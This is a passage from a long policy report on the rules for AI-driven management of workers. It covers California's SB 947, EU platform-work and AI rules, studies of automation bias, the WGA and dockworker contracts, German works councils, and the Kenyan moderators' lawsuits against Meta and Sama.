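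The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions to the drivers and, in a separate case, ordered Ola to explain the fraud scores and earnings profiles it used to manage drivers. These orders gave drivers information but did not restore their accounts. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the order in the account-closure case.

The EU's Court of Justice widened Article 22 that December in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. A scoring company therefore cannot always avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to its customer. The ruling concerned loans, and it is less clear how far it applies to scores that employers produce themselves.

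The warehouse manager who only signs off on the automated firing would probably fail the Amsterdam court's test. The manager with the one-page summary is a harder case, because the court would ask whether she could have reached a different conclusion and had the information to do so. California's law more clearly requires her to check something, but a review that satisfies it might still be symbolic by the Amsterdam court's standard.

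### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive has more specific rules for companies that organise work through apps or websites. It aims to protect more than 28 million people, according to EU institutions cited in *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany's plans. The directive is best known for presuming that platform workers are employees when the facts point to control by the platform. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* explains that a platform that disagrees must prove that the worker is not an employee. The main protections against automated management also apply to self-employed workers.

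Platforms must tell workers, by their first working day, about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotions or private conversations, collect data while people are not working, or use data to predict union activity. They must evaluate how these systems affect workers at least every two years, and must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. The people who oversee the systems must have the training and authority to override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

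A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within another two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

The EU directive's rules are much stronger than SB 947. They apply even if the software was only one consideration in the decision, and they protect the people who oversee it. Without that protection, which SB 947 lacks, a manager who knows that her boss dislikes exceptions may approve a score she doubts. But the directive does not cover pickers in conventional warehouses, because these are not digital labour platforms.

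Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Szabová (2026) reported in August, in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, that progress was slow. The Czech Republic had published a draft but expected its key provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month late. Germany was still drafting its law in May and did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). Both reports predate the deadline, so they do not show which states met it.

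The delay matters because a directive does not generally bind private companies until a state has put it into national law. A courier in a country that has missed the deadline cannot simply sue a platform for breaking the directive. The European Commission can take the state to court, but that is slow. In the meantime, the courier can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

The EU's AI Act will apply to ordinary employers such as the warehouse. It classes AI that evaluates workers or influences decisions on promotion and dismissal as high-risk. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system, a requirement similar to the advance notice that Newsom rejected in SB 7. The EU duty was to start on 2 August 2026, but the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's technology laws, moves the date to 2 December 2027. California's duties will begin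 five months before that.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Experimental evidence gives reason to doubt that human review reliably corrects an AI's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with one that had no racial preference, participants picked white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases, although the candidates had comparable qualifications and participants were free to ignore the recommendations. The study was conducted online with no real jobs at stake, and it tested hiring rather than firing.

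*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals with relevant experience in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

Both of these studies concern bias, which is difficult to see in a single case. Medical experiments offer a cleaner test because there is a correct answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases and advice from a chatbot to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training. Half received correct advice throughout, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 85% in the first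 group and 73% in the second. The doctors rejected some of the errors, but their training was not enough to protect them.

Expertise partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify breast scans after seeing a suggestion they believed came from AI. The most experienced readers were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced were correct only 20% of the time when it was wrong.

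The best evidence on the other side comes from real decisions at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. A software fault had made some risk scores wrong. Nobody had told the call workers, but they were still less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong than when it was right. They had spoken to the caller and could consult the family's records, so they had information that did not depend on the score.

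*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a larger review that combined 106 experiments, is consistent with this explanation. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The experiments covered many tasks, few of them similar to deciding on a dismissal, so the average is a poor predictor for any one workplace.

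This suggests that a warehouse supervisor who knows about the broken conveyor may catch an error that someone in a distant personnel office would miss. It also suggests that the legislature removed the wrong part of SB 947. The signed law lets reviewers look again at the same data the software used, without the independent investigation that would have given them information it lacked.

The order of the steps may also matter. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting AI advice, such as asking for their own answer first. In an experiment with 199 people, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, but participants liked them less. An employer could ask a manager to assess the picker's file before showing her the score. Neither SB 947 nor the EU rules require this.

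Time also limits human review. A manager who must review 60 dismissals in an eight-hour day has at most eight minutes for each. SB 947 sets no minimum review time and does not require employers to report how often reviewers overrule the system. Without such reports, outsiders could not tell whether a reviewer who never disagrees with the system has excellent software or is not reading the files.

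### Employers' objections and the unions' replies

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). It had called SB 7 "sweeping", asked for a "thoughtful, targeted approach" and welcomed the veto (CalChamber, 2025). SB 947 partly meets that request by dropping SB 7's requirements for advance notices and a list of systems. The remaining costs fall mainly on employers who rely on a score to dismiss workers, and reading a worker's file before firing them is an ordinary expense.

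State senator Choi (2025) complained that SB 7 would reach routine tools such as spreadsheets. This objection has some merit, and it also applies to the new law, which uses the same definition. A plain attendance table is exempt as a dataset, but a spreadsheet that uses data analytics to rank employees could be covered. An employer with a simple points formula will probably need legal advice. Still, a bad formula in a spreadsheet can lead to someone being fired as easily as a bad machine-learning model can.

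Choi also called it unfair that unions could waive the rules in their contracts. SB 947 keeps this option, but the contract must waive the law explicitly and must itself protect workers from management by algorithm. A union could therefore bargain for AI rules better suited to its workplace, but a weak union might accept worse terms, and the law does not define how much protection is enough.

The unions reply mainly with arguments about dignity and control. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said that "we cannot have workplaces where humans are fired by AI". McNerney's office adds that employers can choose from more than 550 products for managing workers by software. It also says that automated systems have caused people to lose their jobs by mistake, but gives no estimate of how often. The number of products shows there is a market, but is little guide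 to how many employers let software make the final decision.

Supporters also disagree about how much they have won. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) called the package "the strongest AI guardrails anywhere in the country". Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center described it as a breakthrough, but told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that there was "much more to be done". She also said there were "literally no rules of the road" for employers' use of monitoring and algorithms, which overstates the gap. CDF Labor Law notes that California's civil rights regulations have covered discrimination by automated systems since October 2025, but those regulations would not help a picker whose score was wrong for reasons unrelated to race, sex or another protected characteristic.

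### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government could still prevent SB 947 from working. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

President Donald Trump then tried to get some of the same result without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered burdensome. He threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. He also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules, and the White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026.

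An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that SB 947 conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or Congress would have to pass a law that overrides it. The administration still preferred lighter rules when Newsom signed the bill. The day before, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions, Trump had hosted technology executives at the White House and promoted "self-regulation".

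SB 947 is more vulnerable to federal preemption than older employment law because it applies specifically to automated systems. A federal ban on state AI laws could remove its requirement that employers corroborate a score, but leave in place a general rule against punishing workers for missing a quota that allows no bathroom breaks. That rule applies whether a computer or a supervisor counts the work.

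## Union contracts that limit AI in film writing and ports

A federal ban on state AI laws would probably not affect union contracts, because these are private agreements that federal law already enforces. Two unions have negotiated detailed limits on automation without needing a new law on AI. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, won AI terms from the Hollywood studios in 2023 and added to them in 2026. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts won limits on automated machinery in a contract they ratified in February 2025.

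### How a contract term becomes enforceable

US employers must bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions. If the union thinks an employer has broken the resulting contract, it files a formal complaint called a grievance. The two sides try to settle it, and if they fail, it goes to an arbitrator, a private judge whom both sides have agreed to obey. Courts generally enforce the arbitrator's ruling without reconsidering the merits.

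The dockworkers' complaint procedure can be fast. Their union is the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX) bargains for the shipping lines and terminal operators. Under USMX's *Master Contract*, a complaint goes first to a local committee of three managers and three union representatives. If the committee holds no hearing within 30 days and nobody agreed to an extension, the side that complained wins. Appeals go to a larger joint committee and then to an arbitrator. The head of either organisation can ask to skip these steps, and an arbitrator must then convene a hearing within 24 hours of the request. If an employer ignores a final committee decision, the union may refuse to work for that employer, despite the contract's general ban on strikes.

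A dockworker can see a new crane, and the union has the staff and money to pursue a complaint about it, whereas a New York job applicant may never learn that software screened her.

### What the writers won

The studios at first thought it was too early to bargain over AI and wanted to wait until 2026, as Fortune (2023) reported. They gave way during a 148-day strike, according to the WGA's summary of the deal (2023).

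Writers worried that a studio would generate a draft script with AI and then hire a writer only to revise it. Revision pays much less than original work (*Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*, 2023). Article 72 of the contract (WGA, 2023) removes most of that saving. Under it, AI is not a person and so cannot be a "writer", and its output is not "literary material", the contract's term for the writing that earns pay and credit.

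If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite, it must pay her at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the supplement due to a writer who starts with no assigned material. The AI draft cannot count as source material when the guild decides her credit. It also cannot deprive her of "separated rights", which let the originator of a story keep some control over other uses of it. If the studio then hires a second writer to revise her version, he gets the ordinary rewrite minimum.

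The studio must also tell a writer when material it supplies came from AI. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio consents, and the result then counts as their own work. But "the company can't require the writer to use AI software", according to WGA West's guide for members, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A studio can still require software that produces no written material, such as a plagiarism checker.

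The pay and credit terms cover only AI material that nobody has published or exploited before, so a studio might try to avoid them by putting an AI-generated story online and then assigning it to a writer as an existing work. Article 72 forbids publishing AI material in order to evade the rules. This gives the guild grounds for a complaint, though an arbitrator would have to decide what the studio's purpose was, which could be difficult.

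Article 72 does not ban AI-generated scripts, and a studio that used one without hiring a writer would owe no rewrite fee under it. The 2023 deal also did not stop studios from training AI on scripts they own, as Fortune noted. The guild only reserved its right to argue that such training is unlawful or breaches writers' rights.

### The 2026 round

The 2026 contract addresses training only by requiring notice. The new text, in a second memorandum from WGA (2026), requires a studio to notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts to train an AI system. The duty applies only if the licence goes to an unaffiliated company, the studio gets paid, and the system is commercially available to the public and will create new outputs. A studio that trains its own model on its own scripts therefore has no duty to give notice under this clause.

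The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any", but the studio does not have to share the money from it. WGA West's guide describes the required notice as "including any remuneration for writers", which sounds firmer than the contract. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* is closer to the contract when it calls licensing "slightly more onerous" than before.

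Health insurance was a bigger priority than AI in the talks. In its summary of the deal, the WGA (2026) calls the health fund "a key focus" and puts the companies' new contributions to it at $280 million. The contract runs until 1 May 2030, a year longer than the previous one. Until then, the guild can call meetings about AI at least twice a year, but Article 72 does not oblige studios to accept new terms at them. The contract's definition of AI, whose examples include ChatGPT and Dall-E as they were in 2023, could therefore stay the same for four years, which is a long time for such a definition.

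### What the dockworkers won

The ILA went on strike for three days in October 2024, then returned to work after employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, on condition that the two sides also settled their dispute over automation. According to Fortune (2025), the January deal gave ports more freedom to introduce technology but required them to hire workers when they did. The ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen’s Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025) reports that nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract.

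| Technology | Rule until 30 September 2030 |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment | Barred |
| Remotely operated cranes that load and unload ships | Barred |
| Other new technology, including software | Needs an agreement on staffing and job protections, or an arbitrator's ruling |
| Minor technology with no effect on jobs or hours | Can skip the procedure if union and employer co-chairs agree |
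| New yard cranes, which may be remotely operated | At least one union operator per crane when ships and trucks are both using the terminal |
| Yard cranes on rails that were already in use | Current staffing continues |

Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reported that employers would also add a job for each semi-automated crane already in use, but the contract does not change those cranes' staffing.

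An employer that wants new technology must notify the union before buying it and describe its effects and the staff it needs. Local negotiators have 120 days to agree. If they fail, a national committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to resolve the dispute, and any remaining issues must go to arbitration within another 30. A terminal might therefore wait six months before arbitration begins. The union can delay the technology and bargain over it but cannot veto it, because the arbitrator makes the final decision.

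The union can later demand an audit by an outsider whom both sides choose. An employer that introduces technology in violation of these rules must pay $10,000 a day into a local fund that supplements dockworkers' wages. Thirty days of payments would total $300,000, the same as the penalty for 600 violations of California's SB 947 at $500 each.

The ban on full automation may matter less than it seems. The contract defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so an employer could argue that equipment with one remote supervisor is not fully automated. The employer would still have to go through the consent procedure, and the rule of one operator per crane is much harder to dispute. There was also little full automation for the ban to prevent at first. *Container Port Automation*, published in 2021 by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD,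 found that fully automated container terminals "do not yet exist", as quoted in Freight News.

### Does port automation pay?

These limits would be expensive if automation made ports much more productive, but there is little evidence on whether it does. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed 34 port authorities, terminal operators, unions and other organisations for *Port Infrastructure* (2024). It also searched for published studies but did not find enough to draw broad conclusions.

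Most of the people GAO interviewed said automation could increase capacity, for instance because automated cranes can stack containers closer together. But two terminal operators found that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Some interviewees reported safety gains. One terminal had two or three injuries a month before it adopted automated yard cranes and none in the months since. Some terminals needed fewer gate clerks after automating, while others expanded and needed at least as many workers as before.

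The International Transport Forum concluded that automated terminals were not more productive than conventional ones, and that a port's organisation, location and size mattered more. The UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024), ordered by California's legislature, found little evidence worldwide that large-scale automation had earned back its cost. Between 2015 and 2021, the unionised workforce at Los Angeles and Long Beach grew by 11.2%, compared with 8.4% at other West Coast ports. This is weak evidence that automation was harmless to jobs, because only three of the two ports' 12 terminals had any automation and container traffic rose by more than 30%.

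Studies funded by employers and by the dockworkers' union disagree about the effects of port automation. A report for West Coast employers found that containers moved twice as fast after automation, according to APM Research Lab. In response, a union-funded study reported that the automated terminals had grown larger and taken cargo from neighbouring terminals. It estimated that automation at two terminals eliminated 535,848 hours of dockworkers' work a year, according to Transport Topics' *Port Automation Hurts Economy, Says Study Funded by Longshore Union*. That is roughly 270 full-time jobs, but the estimate does not measure any gains to customers.

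The supply chain expert Chris Tang told CBS News that foreign ports are more advanced "partly because the unions have been blocking" automation. GAO's interviewees also cited labour contracts as one reason. Another was the larger volumes at foreign ports, since automated equipment can take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself.

The staffing rule increases ports' labour costs. From October 2026 the top basic wage is $54 an hour, so an operator who works 2,000 hours a year costs $108,000 before overtime and benefits. Labor Notes reports that the Port of Virginia plans 36 more semi-automated cranes. Staffing each with one such operator would cost about $3.9 million a year, although the port might have employed some of these operators anyway. Shipping lines and their customers would probably pay part of that cost.

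These studies all cover equipment that ports had installed by about 2023. If AI makes automated cranes and vehicles much better before 2030, the limits will cost more than the studies suggest.

### Germany's works councils

In Germany, employees can get a say over technology without a strike. Employees in workplaces with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, which represents union and non-union employees alike, except senior managers. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Germany's Federal Labour Court has long interpreted this to include any technology capable of such monitoring, which covers much ordinary software. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI can call in an expert at the employer's expense.

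A German warehouse with a works council would therefore need an agreement with the council before it scored its pickers. The council could ask for a rule that no one loses a job or shifts because of a score alone. Describing the score as advice might exempt the warehouse from the rules in New York City or California, but not in Germany, where the duty depends on what the software can record rather than on how much weight a manager gives the score.

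This right concerns surveillance, so it offers less protection against job losses. It also does not cover every use of AI at work. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT, because they used it through their own accounts and the company could not see what they did there.

Works councils do not seem to block all technology. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) analysed a 2016 survey of German workplaces. Those with a works council generally had less digital technology than comparable workplaces without one, but where many employees did physically demanding work, councils were associated with more digital technology. Councils may welcome machines that reduce physical strain and resist those that mainly monitor workers, though the survey cannot rule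 out that other differences between the workplaces explain the pattern.

Evidence on working conditions is more indirect. Lane, Williams and Broecke (2023) surveyed more than 5,000 workers in seven countries, including Germany, for the OECD's *The Impact of AI on the Workplace*. Workers whose employers consulted them about new technology tended to report better results from AI. Employers who consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

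### AI clauses before an arbitrator

An early ruling on an AI clause involved the news organisation Politico, which had agreed with its staff union to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI that would materially affect staff's work, and to keep human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract by publishing AI-written live summaries of political events and offering subscribers a tool that produced policy reports. The union proved the violation without examining how the models worked, but the ruling came more than a year after the first summaries appeared in August 2024.

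In Hollywood, WGA West's guide, updated in November 2026, lists the guild's court briefs, letters and support for bills on AI, but no arbitration under Article 72. Studios may be obeying the clause, or the guild may have settled complaints privately. Writers may also not recognise AI material when a studio fails to disclose it.

### Who is left out

Most American workers have no such contract. About 10% of US employees belonged to a union in 2024, and about 6% in the private sector. In South Carolina the figure was 1.7%, according to the UCLA Labor Center. Germany's works councils cover a larger share of workers. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces have a council, but those workplaces tend to be large and employ roughly two-fifths of the workforce.

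Unions can also trade away legal protections. In the 2026 contract, the WGA waived a California law that requires employers to inform workers of their rights, and accepted the studios' promise to make "best efforts" to hand out the state's notice. That concession looks minor, but unions can also waive SB 947.

AI could weaken the unions. Strikes work because employers lose money when work stops, and AI that can do some of the work reduces that loss. In 2023 Mike Schur, a television writer on the guild's bargaining committee, feared that before the next talks the studios might say "we don't need you". The studios did sign for four more years, but the guild's 2026 summary mentions an industry contraction that has reduced the number of jobs, which it does not attribute to AI. Article 72 protects pay only for writers who have jobs. The dockworkers are in a stronger position because, until 2030,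 their employers cannot install the machines that would most help ports withstand a strike.

A union contract generally binds only its parties, so the WGA's terms do not cover an AI company that makes films without signing the guild's agreement. The dockworkers dealt with a similar problem for chassis, the wheeled frames that carry containers on the road. Shipping lines that run shared pools of chassis may sell them only to buyers who agree to keep using ILA members for repairs until September 2030 and to impose the same condition on any later buyer. A union could ask for a comparable clause in contracts with AI vendors. Article 72 has no such clause, and it does not protect the people abroad whom AI developers' contractors hire to label data and screen content.

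## Lawsuits by content moderators and data labellers in Kenya

More than 200 people who screened content or labelled data in Nairobi have gone to court since 2022, mainly against Meta but also against the outsourcing firms Sama and Majorel. Kenyan employment law clearly binds a firm that signs a worker's contract in Nairobi, but it is much less clear whether it also binds the foreign company that commissions the work.

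### What the workers do

A developer that wants to stop its chatbot from describing child abuse can have workers read thousands of passages and mark those that describe it. Engineers then use the marked passages to train a filter, a second model that checks the chatbot's replies before users see them. When users find wordings that the filter misses, workers label those too. Sama's staff in Nairobi labelled passages like these for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Social networks filter posts in a similar way, and moderators review posts that the software cannot classify or that users report.

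Other workers compare a chatbot's answers and pick the better one, and the developer uses their choices to adjust the model. Others label new kinds of data. Former Sama workers say they classified, transcribed and segmented recordings from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

*In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) calls Sama a "middle-man" that handled most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Meta set the rules for what could stay on Facebook, and Sama's Kenyan company hired moderators, some from other African countries, to apply them. There may have been another company between Meta and Sama, because Sama told the court that a Meta contractor, which it did not name, had subcontracted the work to it.

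Some moderators told the Associated Press that they earned 60,000 shillings ($414) a month for eight-hour days, Newsday reported. That is consistent with the $2.20 an hour in their court papers, where they compare it with $18 to $20 for moderators in Europe and the US. The comparison doesn't account for differences in living costs.

### The two main cases

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, filed the first case in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support, and union busting. According to Mersie (2022), he wanted compensation, the same health care and pay scale for outsourced moderators as for Meta's own employees, protection for unions, and an independent human rights audit of the office.

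In January 2023 Sama announced it was leaving content moderation and would make its moderators redundant. Meta moved the work to Majorel. About 185 moderators sued in March, calling the redundancy a sham and a punishment for Motaung's case. They also alleged that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them. Sama replied that it had held several consultation meetings and was abolishing every moderator's job, so it had no need to choose whom to dismiss. Majorel said it alone decided whom to recruit.

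### Suing a company with no local office

Meta argued that it was a foreign company that did not trade in Kenya, so Kenya's constitution and courts had no power over it. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, answered that Facebook had millions of Kenyan users, earned money from them and paid Kenya's digital services tax. She cited an Australian ruling that an American company did business in Australia because it had many paying customers there.

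Meta's lawyer also pointed out that foreign companies can trade in Kenya only after complying with its Companies Act. This argument is weak because accepting it would let a company avoid Kenya's courts by failing to register.

The labour court refused to drop Meta from either case. In the first, Justice Jacob Gakeri held in February 2023 that Motaung needed permission to serve court papers abroad, and let him apply for it. Gakeri granted it almost a year later. In the second, Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi ruled in April 2023 that it did not matter whether the alleged violations took place in a physical or a virtual space in Kenya.

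Meta appealed against both decisions and lost on 20 September 2024. The three judges kept Meta in the cases but did not decide whether it was liable (*Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others*, Kenya Law, 2024). They left it to a trial to establish whether Meta did business in Kenya, whether the violations happened there and whether Meta employed the moderators. These facts were disputed, and Meta had not filed a sworn statement with its applications.

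### Who is the employer?

On 2 June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya ruled that Meta was the moderators' "principal employer" and Sama its agent. The ruling mattered because Meta owed the moderators no notice, redundancy pay or job if Sama alone was their employer. Kenya's Employment Act supported his ruling because its definition of an employer includes an employer's agents and managers. His reasoning and the companies' answers appear in Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024).

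| | Justice Ongaya's view | The companies' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The terms he examined did not identify the employer, and Sama signed as Meta's agent | The contracts named Sama, which accepts that it was the employer |
| Supervision | Meta supervised the work with digital tools | Sama's managers tracked the work |
| Pay | Meta calculated it from digital measurements and provided the money | Meta was not a party to the employment contracts |
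| Sama's role | Recruitment, training, office space and personnel management | An independent company selling Meta a service |

The judge barred Meta and Sama from ending the contracts and extended those about to expire. He also stopped Meta from using Majorel or anyone else to replace the moderators in the region, and ordered proper psychiatric care in place of "wellness counselling". Majorel told the Court of Appeal that the orders had kept it from moderating content and that it had made over 200 of its own staff redundant as a result.

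The Court of Appeal set aside the whole ruling on the same day that it rejected Meta's appeals. It held that Justice Ongaya had in effect written a final judgment before hearing the evidence. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes that day as a significant blow to Meta but leaves out this second judgment. The moderators kept their right to a trial but lost the orders meant to protect them until then.

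Meta told Mersie that it requires its partners to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support" and regularly has them independently audited. But the more closely Meta checks on its contractors, the more it looks like an employer. To avoid being treated as one, a company could supervise its contractors less, which would probably be worse for the workers.

The moderators have two ways around this problem. Mutemi cited an earlier Kenyan decision that a company which assigns and supervises outsourced work can be liable when the work harms someone. Justice Ongaya noted that Kenya's workplace safety law puts duties on whoever controls a workplace, separate from an employer's duties. In the US, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a suit by moderators who worked for its contractors. It admitted no wrongdoing, and no court had to decide who employed them.

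### The medical evidence

In June 2023 the moderators had filed only one medical report, a psychiatrist's letter about a woman with insomnia. By December 2024, Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, had assessed 144 of the roughly 185 claimants and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), anxiety and depression. He rated the PTSD as severe or extremely severe in 81% of cases, or about 117 people. He examined them about a year after they had stopped moderating and found many still in a "precarious emotional state", according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*.

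The 144 had volunteered, and people who felt ill may have been more likely to do so. But even if every other claimant was healthy, more than three-quarters of the group had a diagnosis. It is harder to show that the job was the cause, because nobody had examined the moderators before they started and there was no comparison group, such as Sama staff who did other work. The claimants had also lost their jobs, and some came from Ethiopia, which had been at war. They also stood to gain from a diagnosis, as News Central lists claims that add up to 80 million shillings each, more than 100 years' pay at 60,000 a month.

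The companies deny the claims and say they had professionals on site to look after moderators' mental health. Sama also offered a year of support after the redundancies. Justice Ongaya took these services as a sign that Sama knew the work was hazardous. This is a little unfair to a firm that provides such support, but the services do make it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

### Where the cases stand

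Meta, Sama and the moderators tried mediation in August 2023. The talks failed in October after the moderators rejected an offer as too low, according to DW's *Kenya* (2023). Mutemi accused the companies of stalling. In December Justice Nderi found that Meta had not deliberately defied the court's orders. Sama told TimesLIVE (2023) that it was still eager to find an "amicable solution".

The labour court was due to rule on both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed its decisions without setting a new date, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported. In late April it ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that The Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, was still calling in November for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The April ruling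 came nearly four years after Motaung filed suit, whereas a US dockworkers' leader can get an arbitrator to convene a hearing within 24 hours.

Thirty former Sama workers, including those who say they labelled the glasses recordings, have brought a newer case against Meta and Sama. They say they had to watch sexual and violent material, some of it involving children, and that secrecy agreements stopped them from talking about it. Muthoni reports that they want 3.6 billion shillings, or 100 million each, but 30 claims of 100 million come to 3 billion. They also want the court to void the secrecy agreements. That could matter more to other workers than the money, because a labeller who cannot describe the job to a doctor, a union or a journalist will struggle to prove that it caused harm.

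### Moving the work and shielding the client

In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a Meta contract it had tried to keep, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). One of the 30 claimants says the layoffs followed a leak about the glasses project and were meant to obstruct the workers' complaints.

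A similar dispute is under way in Spain, where the outsourcing firm Telus cut 2,062 jobs in Barcelona in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta. The main unions agreed to the terms, but a smaller union has asked a court to cancel the layoffs, arguing that they were retaliation. More than half of the workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). Companies also end contracts to save money or because software can do more of the work, so the timing alone does not prove retaliation.

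Meta's moderation moved out of Nairobi, and by 2025 a contractor was doing some of it in Accra, Ghana, where moderators complained of similar harm. Moving this work is cheap compared with moving a port or a data centre, although the contractor still has to hire people who speak the right languages.

Kenya's government wants to keep the jobs. A bill introduced in the Senate in 2024 would make outsourcing firms liable for their workers' claims and protect clients from being sued. President William Ruto promoted the change to outsourcing companies that December. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government has "effectively taken the company's side". The bill might well attract clients, but it would leave all the liability with firms that may not control what their workers see or how fast they must work, and that could lose most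 of their income when one client leaves.

### A global standard for platform work

An international rule could give companies less reason to move the work elsewhere. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, decided in June 2025 to draft a binding convention on platform work. It scheduled the final vote for June 2026. The 2025 draft covered online tasks as well as work tied to a location, such as deliveries.

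A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and ILO conventions normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so even one adopted on schedule could not bind any country before mid-2027. It might not help Sama's moderators, because the draft, like the EU's Platform Work Directive, was aimed at digital platforms, and an outsourcing firm with employees in an office may not count as one. Freelance labellers who pick up tasks on a website have a better claim to be covered.

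### What Bangladesh's garment factories had

Clothing brands once made much the same argument as Meta, that another company employed the workers. In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined the accord, which covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers.

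Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. The brands had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from factories that refused to make them. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration. They did so in 2016, and one brand later paid $2.3 million to settle. By the Accord's own count, factories had completed about 90% of the repairs identified in the first inspections by late 2018. That figure measures repairs, not lives saved. Some factories would have made repairs without the Accord, since the government and another group of brands ran their own inspections.

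The brands that signed the Accord accepted duties of their own, so there was no need to settle who employed the garment workers. AI outsourcing has no such commitment, so it also lacks the public inspection reports, the client's duty to help pay for improvements and the workers' right to take the client to arbitration. In June 2023 Justice Ongaya did not have the outsourcing contract between Meta and Sama, and had to infer who was responsible for what from how the companies behaved.

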